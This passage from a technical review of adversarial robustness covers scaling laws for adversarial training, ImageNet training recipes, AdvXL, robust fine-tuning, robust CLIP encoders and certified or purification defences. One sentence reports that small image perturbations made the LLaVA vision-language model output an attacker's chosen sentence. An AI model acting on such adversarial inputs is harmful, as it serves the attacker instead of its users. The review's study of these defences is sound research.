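| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise by about 17 points, and leaving out the real images barely lowers accuracy. A WideResNet would probably gain less because it overfits less.

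Generated pictures help even though the generator normally learns from the same 50,000 pictures and so has no new information about cats or trucks. It contributes learned assumptions about how pictures vary, so the classifier can train on millions of plausible variations instead of the same pictures thousands of times. This fits the theories that attribute the accuracy gap to a shortage of data.

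Robust overfitting seems to disappear with 50 million generated images. Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping, and extending training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs still raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 94.92%.

The trade-off controlled by the TRADES weight β also becomes much weaker. Lowering β from 5 to 2 raised the ViT's clean accuracy from 93.39% to 95.21%, and robust accuracy did not fall (70.98% at β = 5 and 71.22% at β = 2). In the small ResNet-18 described earlier, which was trained without extra data, lowering β reduced robustness by several points.

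### A scaling law for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Developers of language models use such laws to divide a compute budget between the two. To fit one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, using generators of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and equals 0 when they match. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65.

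For perfect generated pictures, with an FID of 0, the law is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and L is the TRADES loss on test pictures under attack. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects the constant 0.48. A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

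accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This accuracy is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

For a network with 267 million weights, the size of a WideResNet-70-16, trained on 500 million perfect pictures, N^0.24 is about 105 and D^0.23 is about 100. The first term is then 0.064 and the second 0.099, which gives a loss of 0.642 and a predicted accuracy of 77.6%. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as many pictures takes a hundred times the compute. The two terms fall to 0.037 and 0.058, the loss falls to 0.575, and predicted accuracy rises about five points to 82.7%.

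Imperfect generated images raise the floor. For a generator with FID f, the constant 0.48 becomes 0.48 · (1 + f)^0.16, and 9.89 becomes 9.89 · (1 + f)^−0.28. The table applies the published constants to several cases.

| Weights | Training pictures | FID | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.6% |
| 267 million | 500 million | 0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 77.6% |
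| 2.67 billion | 5 billion | 0 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 82.7% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | Unlimited | 83.7% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 89.8% |

The top row describes the best network that Bartoldson and colleagues actually trained. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which would be roughly 74.7% under PGD, so the prediction is about a point too low. That error is small for a network slightly outside the fitted range, although the network's training data also included some real pictures.

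The law also implied that it is better to train smaller networks on more images. With the same compute as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% for the smaller network and 93.25% for the older one.

### Comparing compute with language models

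Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training compute as 7822 · N · D FLOPs. The usual estimate for language models is 6 · N · D, where D counts tokens (pieces of words). The first coefficient is about 1,300 times the second, but most of that ratio has nothing to do with attacks, so it is not the factor by which adversarial training multiplies compute.

A convolution applies the same weights at every position in a picture. A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 has three main stages, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions, so it uses each weight 1,024, 256 or 64 times per picture. The average is about 145 because most of the weights are in the last stage. The formula for language models counts one use per token. Weight reuse therefore accounts for a factor of about 145, and adversarial training for a factor of nine, because a TRADES step takes nine times as much compute as a standard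 step. Multiplied together, the two factors give about 1,300.

### How firm is the plateau?

The predicted ceiling of about 90% is an extrapolation to perfect pictures and infinite compute, and nobody can test either condition. The ceiling also depends on the form of the equation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second equation that treats data quality in more detail, and its constant of 0.52 implies a ceiling of about 87%. A third approach, a simple power law fitted to the best results at each level of compute, has no constant and therefore no ceiling. At 10²⁵ FLOPs with one of the better generators, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, while the main equation predicts 0.61. The same straight-line conversion gives accuracies of about 88% and 80%.

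Progress through scale alone is slow under all three approaches. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would require about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times the compute of their best run. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate is imprecise, because the published constants give only about 88.7% at 10³⁰ FLOPs and imply a ceiling of 89.8%, slightly below the human estimate of 90.46%. Small rounding errors in the constants could change the required compute by many orders of magnitude, or mean that the curve never reaches human accuracy, so 10³⁰ is better read as the region where the curve is nearly flat.

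The law predicts accuracy under attack but does not directly predict the gap in clean accuracy. The best network had a clean accuracy of 93.68%, 2.3 points below the 96.0% of a much smaller standard WideResNet-28-10.

### Pictures that also fool people

To find out why accuracy might stop near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers labelled every attacked picture and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an AI model that accepts pictures, also labelled the attacked versions.

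The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 scored 44%. If people got all of the other 7,371 pictures right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, most of the participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had created something that looked like another class, such as a deer with the features of a bird. The rest no longer showed a clear object. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

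This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes the true class of a CIFAR-10 picture, although the benchmark assumes it never does. The exact ceiling is much less certain. Three colleagues who already knew the dataset are a small sample, and nobody attacked their perception directly, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness to a worst-case attack. Some pictures were also hard to label even before the attack. Accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and whether that means percentage points or a proportion, people must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. Those errors account for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%.

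Invalid pictures can affect training as well as testing. In one example, the ten-step attack used in training altered a picture of a horse so that it looked to people like either a horse or a dog, but adversarial training would still teach the model to classify it as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues have not measured how often this happens, but it could contribute to the loss of clean accuracy in much the same way as the flawed objective that Pang and colleagues described.

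### Transformers overtake WideResNets on CIFAR-10

The scaling law's constants describe WideResNets, and a different architecture can do better with the same data. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, for 10,000 epochs, or 500 million images, as many as the best WideResNet was trained on.

| Dataset and budget | ViT-L/2: clean accuracy | ViT-L/2: AutoAttack | Best earlier single network: clean accuracy | Best earlier single network: robust accuracy |
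|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The earlier networks in the table are the RobustBench leaders by lowest known robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues claim a 3.9-point improvement on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, but they compare their network with an older leader at 71.07%. The improvement over the WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues is about 1.3 points. A MeanSparse model still scores slightly higher under AutoAttack, but that figure overstates its robustness, as described earlier.

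The gains in clean accuracy are larger. On CIFAR-100, the robust ViT-L/2 is 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered pictures than the standard WideResNet-28-10 that Bunzel uses as a baseline, and on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget it is 1.0 point more accurate. These comparisons do not show that robust training no longer reduces clean accuracy, because the ViT-L/2 is much larger and was trained with millions of generated pictures, while the WideResNet had only the original training set. The ViT-L/2 is still 3.7 points less accurate than the best standard classifiers on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, and 13.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

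Judging by the reported speed, training the ViT-L/2 took about 43 hours on a large slice of a Google TPU cluster. This is far beyond the budget of most CIFAR-10 research, but within a large company's.

### A better recipe for ImageNet

On ImageNet, better training methods produced large gains without more data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) added changes one at a time to two small networks, ConvNeXt-T (a modern convolutional network) and ViT-S (a vision transformer). The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

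| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, simple augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0% / 37.1% | 61.5% / 31.8% |
| + convolutional stem | 64.2% / 37.6% | 62.8% / 34.4% |
| + start from a standard pretrained network | 69.1% / 42.2% | 71.2% / 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 69.1% / 47.5% | 69.9% / 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs | 72.7% / 49.5% | 72.5% / 48.1% |

The network's original first layer cuts the picture into separate patches. The convolutional stem replaces that layer with a few small, overlapping convolutions. On ConvNeXt-T this hardly changed ℓ∞ robustness, but it raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 28.9% to 40.2%, even though the network was not trained on them. Singh and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement.

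Heavy augmentation mixes, cuts and recolours the training pictures. ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation failed completely from random starting weights. It worked when training started from a standard network, and the augmentation then added 5.3 points of robustness. In total, clean accuracy rose by about 9 points for ConvNeXt-T and 11 for ViT-S, with the same dataset and almost the same number of weights. A good part of the accuracy gap in older ImageNet models therefore came from poor training methods.

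Larger models also help. When ConvNeXt networks with convolutional stems were trained for 50 epochs with this recipe, increasing their size from 29 to 50 to 89 million weights raised clean accuracy from 69.1% to 74.1% to 75.3%, and robust accuracy from 47.5% to 52.4% to 54.4%. The second increase in size improved both accuracies much less than the first.

Singh and colleagues also found a small improvement that needs no further training. When they enlarged test pictures from 224 by 224 to 256 by 256 pixels, their best network's clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.9% and its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. The gain in robustness is surprising, because more pixels give an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. The benefit of more detail evidently outweighed the stronger attack at this budget, but at a budget of 8/255, a larger increase to 288 by 288 made robustness worse.

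### AdvXL

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) extended adversarial training from about a million ImageNet pictures to more than a billion from the web. Its method, AdvXL, saves compute by making most of the training easy:

1. Train for a long time on small pictures, 112 by 112 pixels or less, with an attack of one or two steps.
2. Train briefly on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with a three-step attack.
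3. For the largest networks, finish with a very short stage at 336 by 336 pixels.

Halving the width and height of an image leaves a vision transformer with a quarter as many patches to process. In tests with a medium-sized ViT-B/16, this cut total compute by about three-quarters and reduced clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Removing patches at random saved as much compute but lowered accuracy far more.

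The short second stage is essential. Without it, the network trained on small images reached only 39.3% accuracy under PGD. Strengthening the first-stage attack from one step to three left robust accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text half of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. This text network, which stays fixed during training, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image, even after an attack has altered the image to make the match worse.

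*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports how accuracy changed as the networks and datasets grew. Every run included the original ImageNet images. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 13 million images.

| Network | Additional data | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
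| ViT-H/14 | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, same number of training steps | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million web pictures | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion web pictures | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A larger model helps more when it has more training data. Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with ImageNet alone, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. With the amount of training held fixed, more varied images also raised ViT-L's clean accuracy by 1.0 point and its robust accuracy by 1.4 points. These results show no sign of a plateau, though they stop well short of the 90% at which one might appear.

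The largest network, a ViT-g with a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, where the previous record was 59.6%. Although AdvXL trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, the network also reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. Both results were at least about 13 points above the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models. Training took about 12 times the compute of the previous record holder. At full resolution with strong attacks throughout, it would have taken about 250 times as much.

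### How large is AdvXL's accuracy gap?

Rising clean accuracy alone does not show that the gap is closing, because standard classifiers also improve with size and data. The right comparison would be with a standard ViT-g trained on the same images, but the AdvXL paper does not include one. Bunzel's general references allow a rough estimate of the gap.

| Standard reference on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Gap for AdvXL's ViT-g |
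|---|---|---|
| Best published model (CoCa) | 91.0% | −7.1 points |
| Median of the ten best | 89.85% | −6.0 points |
| Median of all entries | 82.6% | +1.3 points |

CoCa is the most useful of these, since it also had a huge training set. A standard ViT-g trained on AdvXL's data would probably not beat the record, so adversarial training probably lowers AdvXL's clean accuracy by at most about 7 points. A loss of that size still means misclassifying 16.1% of clean pictures instead of 9.0%. The previous most robust network, with 78.9% clean accuracy, was 12.1 points below the same record.

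The weights of AdvXL's two largest networks can be downloaded, but researchers still rely on older models. Two of the four main high-performing robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, are ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Both date from 2023 and have robust accuracies below 60%.

### Standard classifiers trained on more data

If scale helps robust classifiers so much, enough ordinary data might make standard classifiers robust without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, nearly all trained without attacks, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They changed the test pictures in six ways: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of overlaid geometric pattern, inserted objects,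 common corruptions, and artistic styles. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures a model classified correctly before the change that it got wrong afterwards.

Models trained on ten times as much data had a success rate about 3.2 points lower on average. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures lowers the success rate by about 2 points.

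The quality of the data may matter more than these averages suggest. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well. Since these models also differ in design and training method, the comparison can't isolate the effect of selecting the data.

None of these changes is a worst-case attack, because Zimmerli and colleagues did not use the models' gradients or search for the most damaging small perturbation. Many of the changes are also plainly visible. A standard classifier can do well on such images and still fail completely under PGD, as the standard WideResNet-28-10 does on CIFAR-10. The study therefore supports using larger standard models to protect against natural and stylistic changes, but it gives no reason to expect more ordinary data to replace adversarial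 training.

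## Can robustness be added to a standard pretrained classifier?

Brief adversarial training can make a standard pretrained network robust, sometimes within a few hours. It can also destroy much of what the network learned earlier, unless the training keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones. Other methods leave the classifier's weights unchanged and combine it with additional networks. These methods require more computation for each prediction, and they don't make the standard classifier's own input gradient robust.

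### Why early updates can damage pretrained features

Like the longer ImageNet training of Singh and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning starts from standard weights, but it usually lasts only a few epochs. The risk of removing features that the network needs for ordinary pictures is greatest at the start. Small attacks change a standard network's features drastically, so the adversarial loss is high and the first updates strongly favour features that change less. If the task is new, the last layer starts with random weights, so the first updates contain little information about which features are worth keeping.

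Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned six standard networks on five small datasets for 50 epochs. When they trained without attacks, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. When they trained with attacks at a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, until about epoch 25 on car models, and until after epoch 30 on aircraft types. Longer delays tended to accompany larger losses of final accuracy.

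Their remedy is to train without attacks for 12 epochs, raise the budget steadily until epoch 37, and then hold it at its full value. The table shows results for a ConvNeXt network at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack.

| Dataset | Standard start, fixed budget | Standard start, gradual budget | Robust start, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.60% / 4.50% | 78.40% / 38.00% | 78.30% / 62.00% |
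| Cars | 69.60% / 43.20% | 88.90% / 57.70% | 86.10% / 68.40% |
| Caltech256 (varied objects) | 83.27% / 61.54% | 89.41% / 61.45% | 85.20% / 67.11% |

Increasing the attack budget gradually prevents the collapse on aircraft, but a robustly pretrained network reaches the same clean accuracy on that task and is 24 points more accurate under attack. The increase has to be gradual. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from no attack to the full budget, accuracy usually fell back to its starting level and didn't recover.

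### Anchoring a network to its original outputs

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, measured the early damage in image retrieval. A place-recognition network turns a camera picture into a list of numbers called a descriptor, and the system reports the location of the database picture with the nearest descriptor. Top-1 recall is the share of searches that return the right place. The two released models in the study, SuperVLAD and BoQ, build on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. Attacks of 1/255 reduced their top-1 recall to 0.2% or less on all four test sets.

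Kira and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with an anchored version. Both started with one attack-free epoch and then raised the attack budget gradually. After three epochs, plain adversarial training had lost 9.5 points of clean recall on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ, while the anchored method had lost 2.2 and 1.4. Raising the budget gradually was therefore not enough on its own to protect the pretrained features.

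The anchor is an extra term in the loss:

‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

Here f is the network in training and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The anchor term penalizes the distance between f's descriptor of the attacked picture and f₀'s descriptor of the clean one. The ordinary ranking loss only requires an attacked picture to be closer to pictures of the same place than to pictures of other places. Many arrangements of descriptors satisfy this, including some that work badly on clean pictures. The anchor term gives each attacked picture a specific target, taken from an arrangement that already works.

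Before the experiments, Kira and colleagues capped the loss of clean recall at 5 points, measured on validation images. Within that limit, the anchored method reached 47.3% recall under attack on SuperVLAD and 55.3% on BoQ, averaged over budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Plain adversarial training produced no robust model within the limit, and it overtook the anchored method only after losing 14.3 points of clean recall on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ.

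The two methods also used different ranking losses, but the anchor seems to account for most of the difference in their results. A version with the new ranking loss and no anchor lost 11.1 points of clean recall at its most robust. In short trials, freezing four of the transformer's early blocks instead of using the anchor left almost no robustness within the limit.

The anchor also limits how far a network can adapt. On the test sets at 4/255, the most robust plain models scored an average of 9.2 points higher than the anchored ones on SuperVLAD and 5.6 points higher on BoQ. The validation limit also didn't hold in unfamiliar conditions. On two test sets with strong changes of season or lighting, the anchored models lost 17 to 24 points of clean recall. Some of this loss comes from fine-tuning itself, since SuperVLAD lost 6.5 points on one of these sets after the same training without attacks.

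Adversarial fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is an ordinary network whose own input gradient should be robust, as after adversarial training from scratch. Longer attacks and restarts did not lower the anchored SuperVLAD's recall, which suggests that its gradients are not misleading. However, Kira and colleagues did not try gradient-free attacks.

### Robust CLIP encoders

CLIP can classify images into classes it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Its text encoder turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a list of numbers (an embedding), and its image encoder does the same for the image. CLIP then predicts the class whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image embedding. Robust versions usually change only the image encoder.

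TeCoA, the first of these methods, applies ordinary adversarial training to ImageNet. If s_k is the similarity between the attacked picture and the text for class k, its loss is

−log( exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) )

where y is the correct class. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses. The loss protects only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so similarities to other texts can change freely. It also ignores the length of the image embedding, which other systems built on CLIP may use.

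Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text. Its loss is just the anchor term, which Kira and colleagues adopted from FARE. If the loss were zero, the new encoder would give every attacked picture the clean picture's original embedding, so all of CLIP's zero-shot predictions would stay the same.

The table gives results for a large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14. The zero-shot columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the robust figures come from two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

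| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet than the original model because it was trained with ImageNet labels. On the other datasets, it loses about twice as much clean accuracy as FARE when both are trained at 2/255.

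The averages combine very different results across datasets. FARE trained at 2/255 loses less than 1 point on STL-10, a dataset of common objects, but falls from 62.6% to 25.4% on satellite pictures. The averages also slightly overstate robustness. On PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes, FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean pictures and 50.2% under attack at 2/255. It probably gives nearly every picture the same answer, yet PCAM contributes almost 4 points to its 45.9% average under attack.

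Schlarmann and colleagues report that fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. CLIP's training processed 12.8 billion images, while two epochs of ImageNet process about 2.6 million. Each ImageNet image took roughly eight times the usual compute because of the ten-step attack.

The new encoder can also replace the original in larger systems without retraining them. LLaVA is a language model that uses CLIP to process pictures. Under attacks of size 4/255, it produced the attacker's chosen sentence in all 150 trials with the original encoder, and in none with either encoder trained at 4/255.

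### Later methods for CLIP

Most later methods combine a classification loss with a constraint that keeps the model close to the original. PMG-AFT keeps the class probabilities close to the original model's. AGFT trains on softened versions of the original model's probabilities instead of labels, and QT-AFT adds detailed captions to FARE's approach. TGA-ZSR trains the model to link the text to the same parts of the picture as the original model did. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA and FARE, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to generate the training attacks.

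Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, analysed what different anchors protect. FARE penalizes embedding shifts equally in every direction, including directions that hardly affect meaning. Matching class probabilities penalizes only shifts that change how the listed classes compare. The paper's method, TRAG, slightly varies the text encoder's input, records the directions in which the text embedding moves, and penalizes shifts in the image embedding most in those directions.

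They tested the methods on a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, at 2/255. The averages cover ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% | – |
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 4.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57% | 29.32% | 7.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 6.2 |
| QT-AFT | 56.07% | 29.86% | 3.3 |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 3.0 |
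| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 4.6 |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 4.1 |

TRAG beats FARE by 2.5 points on clean images and 5.8 under attack, but little of this gain comes from its new anchor. When Cui and colleagues used an ordinary anchor that treats all directions equally in the same training procedure, the model reached 58.69% accuracy on clean images and 34.44% under attack. Combining an anchor with a classification loss evidently matters more than the anchor's shape.

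The table may also understate the performance of TeCoA, which was trained for its original ten epochs. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that TeCoA works better with two epochs, a different optimiser and ten attack steps instead of two.

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced ImageNet with a million captioned pictures from the web and trained the encoder to match each attacked picture with its caption. Adding an anchor on the embeddings raised average clean accuracy on 14 datasets from 54.27% to 57.50% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 (from 34.94% to 35.01%). Adding a second anchor, on the probabilities, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 37.74% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.84%.

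Results for TGA-ZSR conflict. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024) introduced the method and reports a large gain in robustness over FARE, but Cui and colleagues found no average gain. When Xing and colleagues retrained it, it scored 37.93% under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, so that version had almost no real robustness, and misleading gradients probably inflated its PGD score. The version that Cui and colleagues trained still scored 29.32% under two of AutoAttack's attacks at twice the budget, so the failure may depend on the training settings.

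Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, turned the protection of clean pictures into an explicit limit. Their method minimises FARE's loss subject to

‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖² ≤ ρ · ‖ f₀(x) ‖²

where ρ sets how far a clean embedding may move. A small additional network raises the penalty for pictures that exceed the limit. Compared with FARE at a training budget of 4/255, this raised the average zero-shot accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 44.7% to 50.2% on clean pictures and from 18.2% to 22.5% at 4/255.

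It also helps outside CLIP. Khodabandeh and colleagues report 80.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% accuracy under attack at 4/255 for a medium-sized DINOv2 network trained at 8/255 with a fixed ImageNet classification layer. FARE reached 69.4% and 44.1%.

All these methods produce an encoder that resists attacks by itself. The user can follow the encoder's own input gradient for any class that a phrase can describe.

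### Changes after training

MixedNUTS averages the class probabilities of a standard classifier, g, and a robust one, h:

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

An attacker can usually make g assign a probability of 1 to a wrong class. The correct class still beats that wrong class if h rates the correct class as more probable by a margin greater than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8.

Robust classifiers are often too unsure to have a lead that the standard classifier can't overturn, but they tend to be more confident when they are right. MixedNUTS uses this tendency by transforming the robust classifier's scores to widen its large leads. In a simplified case with two classes, multiplying the scores by 3 changes probabilities of 60% and 40% to about 77% and 23%, a lead of 0.54 that the standard classifier can't overturn. Probabilities of 51% and 49% become only 53% and 47%, so on a clean picture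 the more accurate standard classifier can still correct a low-confidence mistake.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS adds nearly 8 points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 95.23%, which is 4.27 points below the best standard model. Bunzel found this to be the smallest such gap among 98 robust models. Each prediction requires running both networks. The mixture's input gradient includes the standard network's gradient, so a user who needs a robust gradient should take it from the robust network alone.

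MeanSparse, the filtering step for already robust networks, replaces a feature's value with the feature's average whenever the two are close. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.1, every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2, so an attack that moves the value from 2.03 to 2.08 has no effect. MeanSparse leaves values farther from the average unchanged, since they are more likely to help identify the class.

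Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The stronger attacks described earlier erased both gains. The gains may have come partly from the flat regions, where the gradient is zero and can't guide an attack. The underlying network already had a robust input gradient, so MeanSparse doesn't provide one to standard classifiers.

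### Randomized smoothing with a denoiser

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

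R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound (above one half) on the probability of the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The guarantee depends on the number of copies because p has to be estimated. Suppose σ = 0.25 and every copy gets the same answer. With 1,000 copies, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the radius is 0.95.

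Standard classifiers do badly on such noisy pictures, so a denoiser first cleans each copy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Each copy needs one pass through the denoiser and one through the classifier, so certifying a prediction with 100,000 copies takes 200,000 passes, far more than making a prediction without a certificate.

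Later attacks can't overturn a correctly computed certificate, apart from the small chance that a sampling error made it wrong. But on a picture with 150,528 values, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 0.33/255, much less than the 4/255 that RobustBench uses. The classifier inside the system is still a standard one with a fragile input gradient, and only its average over many noisy copies of the picture is smoother.

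### Diffusion purification

Purification also adds noise to a picture, but a diffusion model then removes it over many small steps before classification. The noise is meant to drown out the attack, and the denoising is meant to restore a natural picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses about 100 denoising passes for a CIFAR-10 picture, followed by one pass through the classifier. The paper reported about 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 with a standard WideResNet-28-10.

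An attacker has to differentiate through all these steps and allow for noise that changes on every run. Lee and Kim (2023) did this more effectively in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* by computing the gradient with fewer steps and averaging it over repeated runs. Their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 47%, about 20 points below that of the robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, a model that needs only one pass.

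For CLIP, *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes several test-time defences, including CLIPure, which purifies the embedding instead of the image. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a text-to-image model to protect zero-shot classifiers without the large training set that TeCoA needs. Putting a purifier in front of a classifier leaves the classifier's own input gradient as fragile as before. A user can differentiate through the whole system, but that gradient takes a lot of compute, varies from run to run and depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

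## Why are most pretrained classifiers not adversarially trained?

Developers of pretrained classifiers are judged mostly on clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowers. That is probably why the default version of a model is a standard one. Developers could also offer a robust version, since fine-tuning can produce one with fairly little compute, but they rarely do, most likely because few users ask for one. These explanations are inferred from what developers publish, because PyTorch's list of pretrained weights and the release notes of timm, another large model library, don't include a reason.

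### How many robust models are there?

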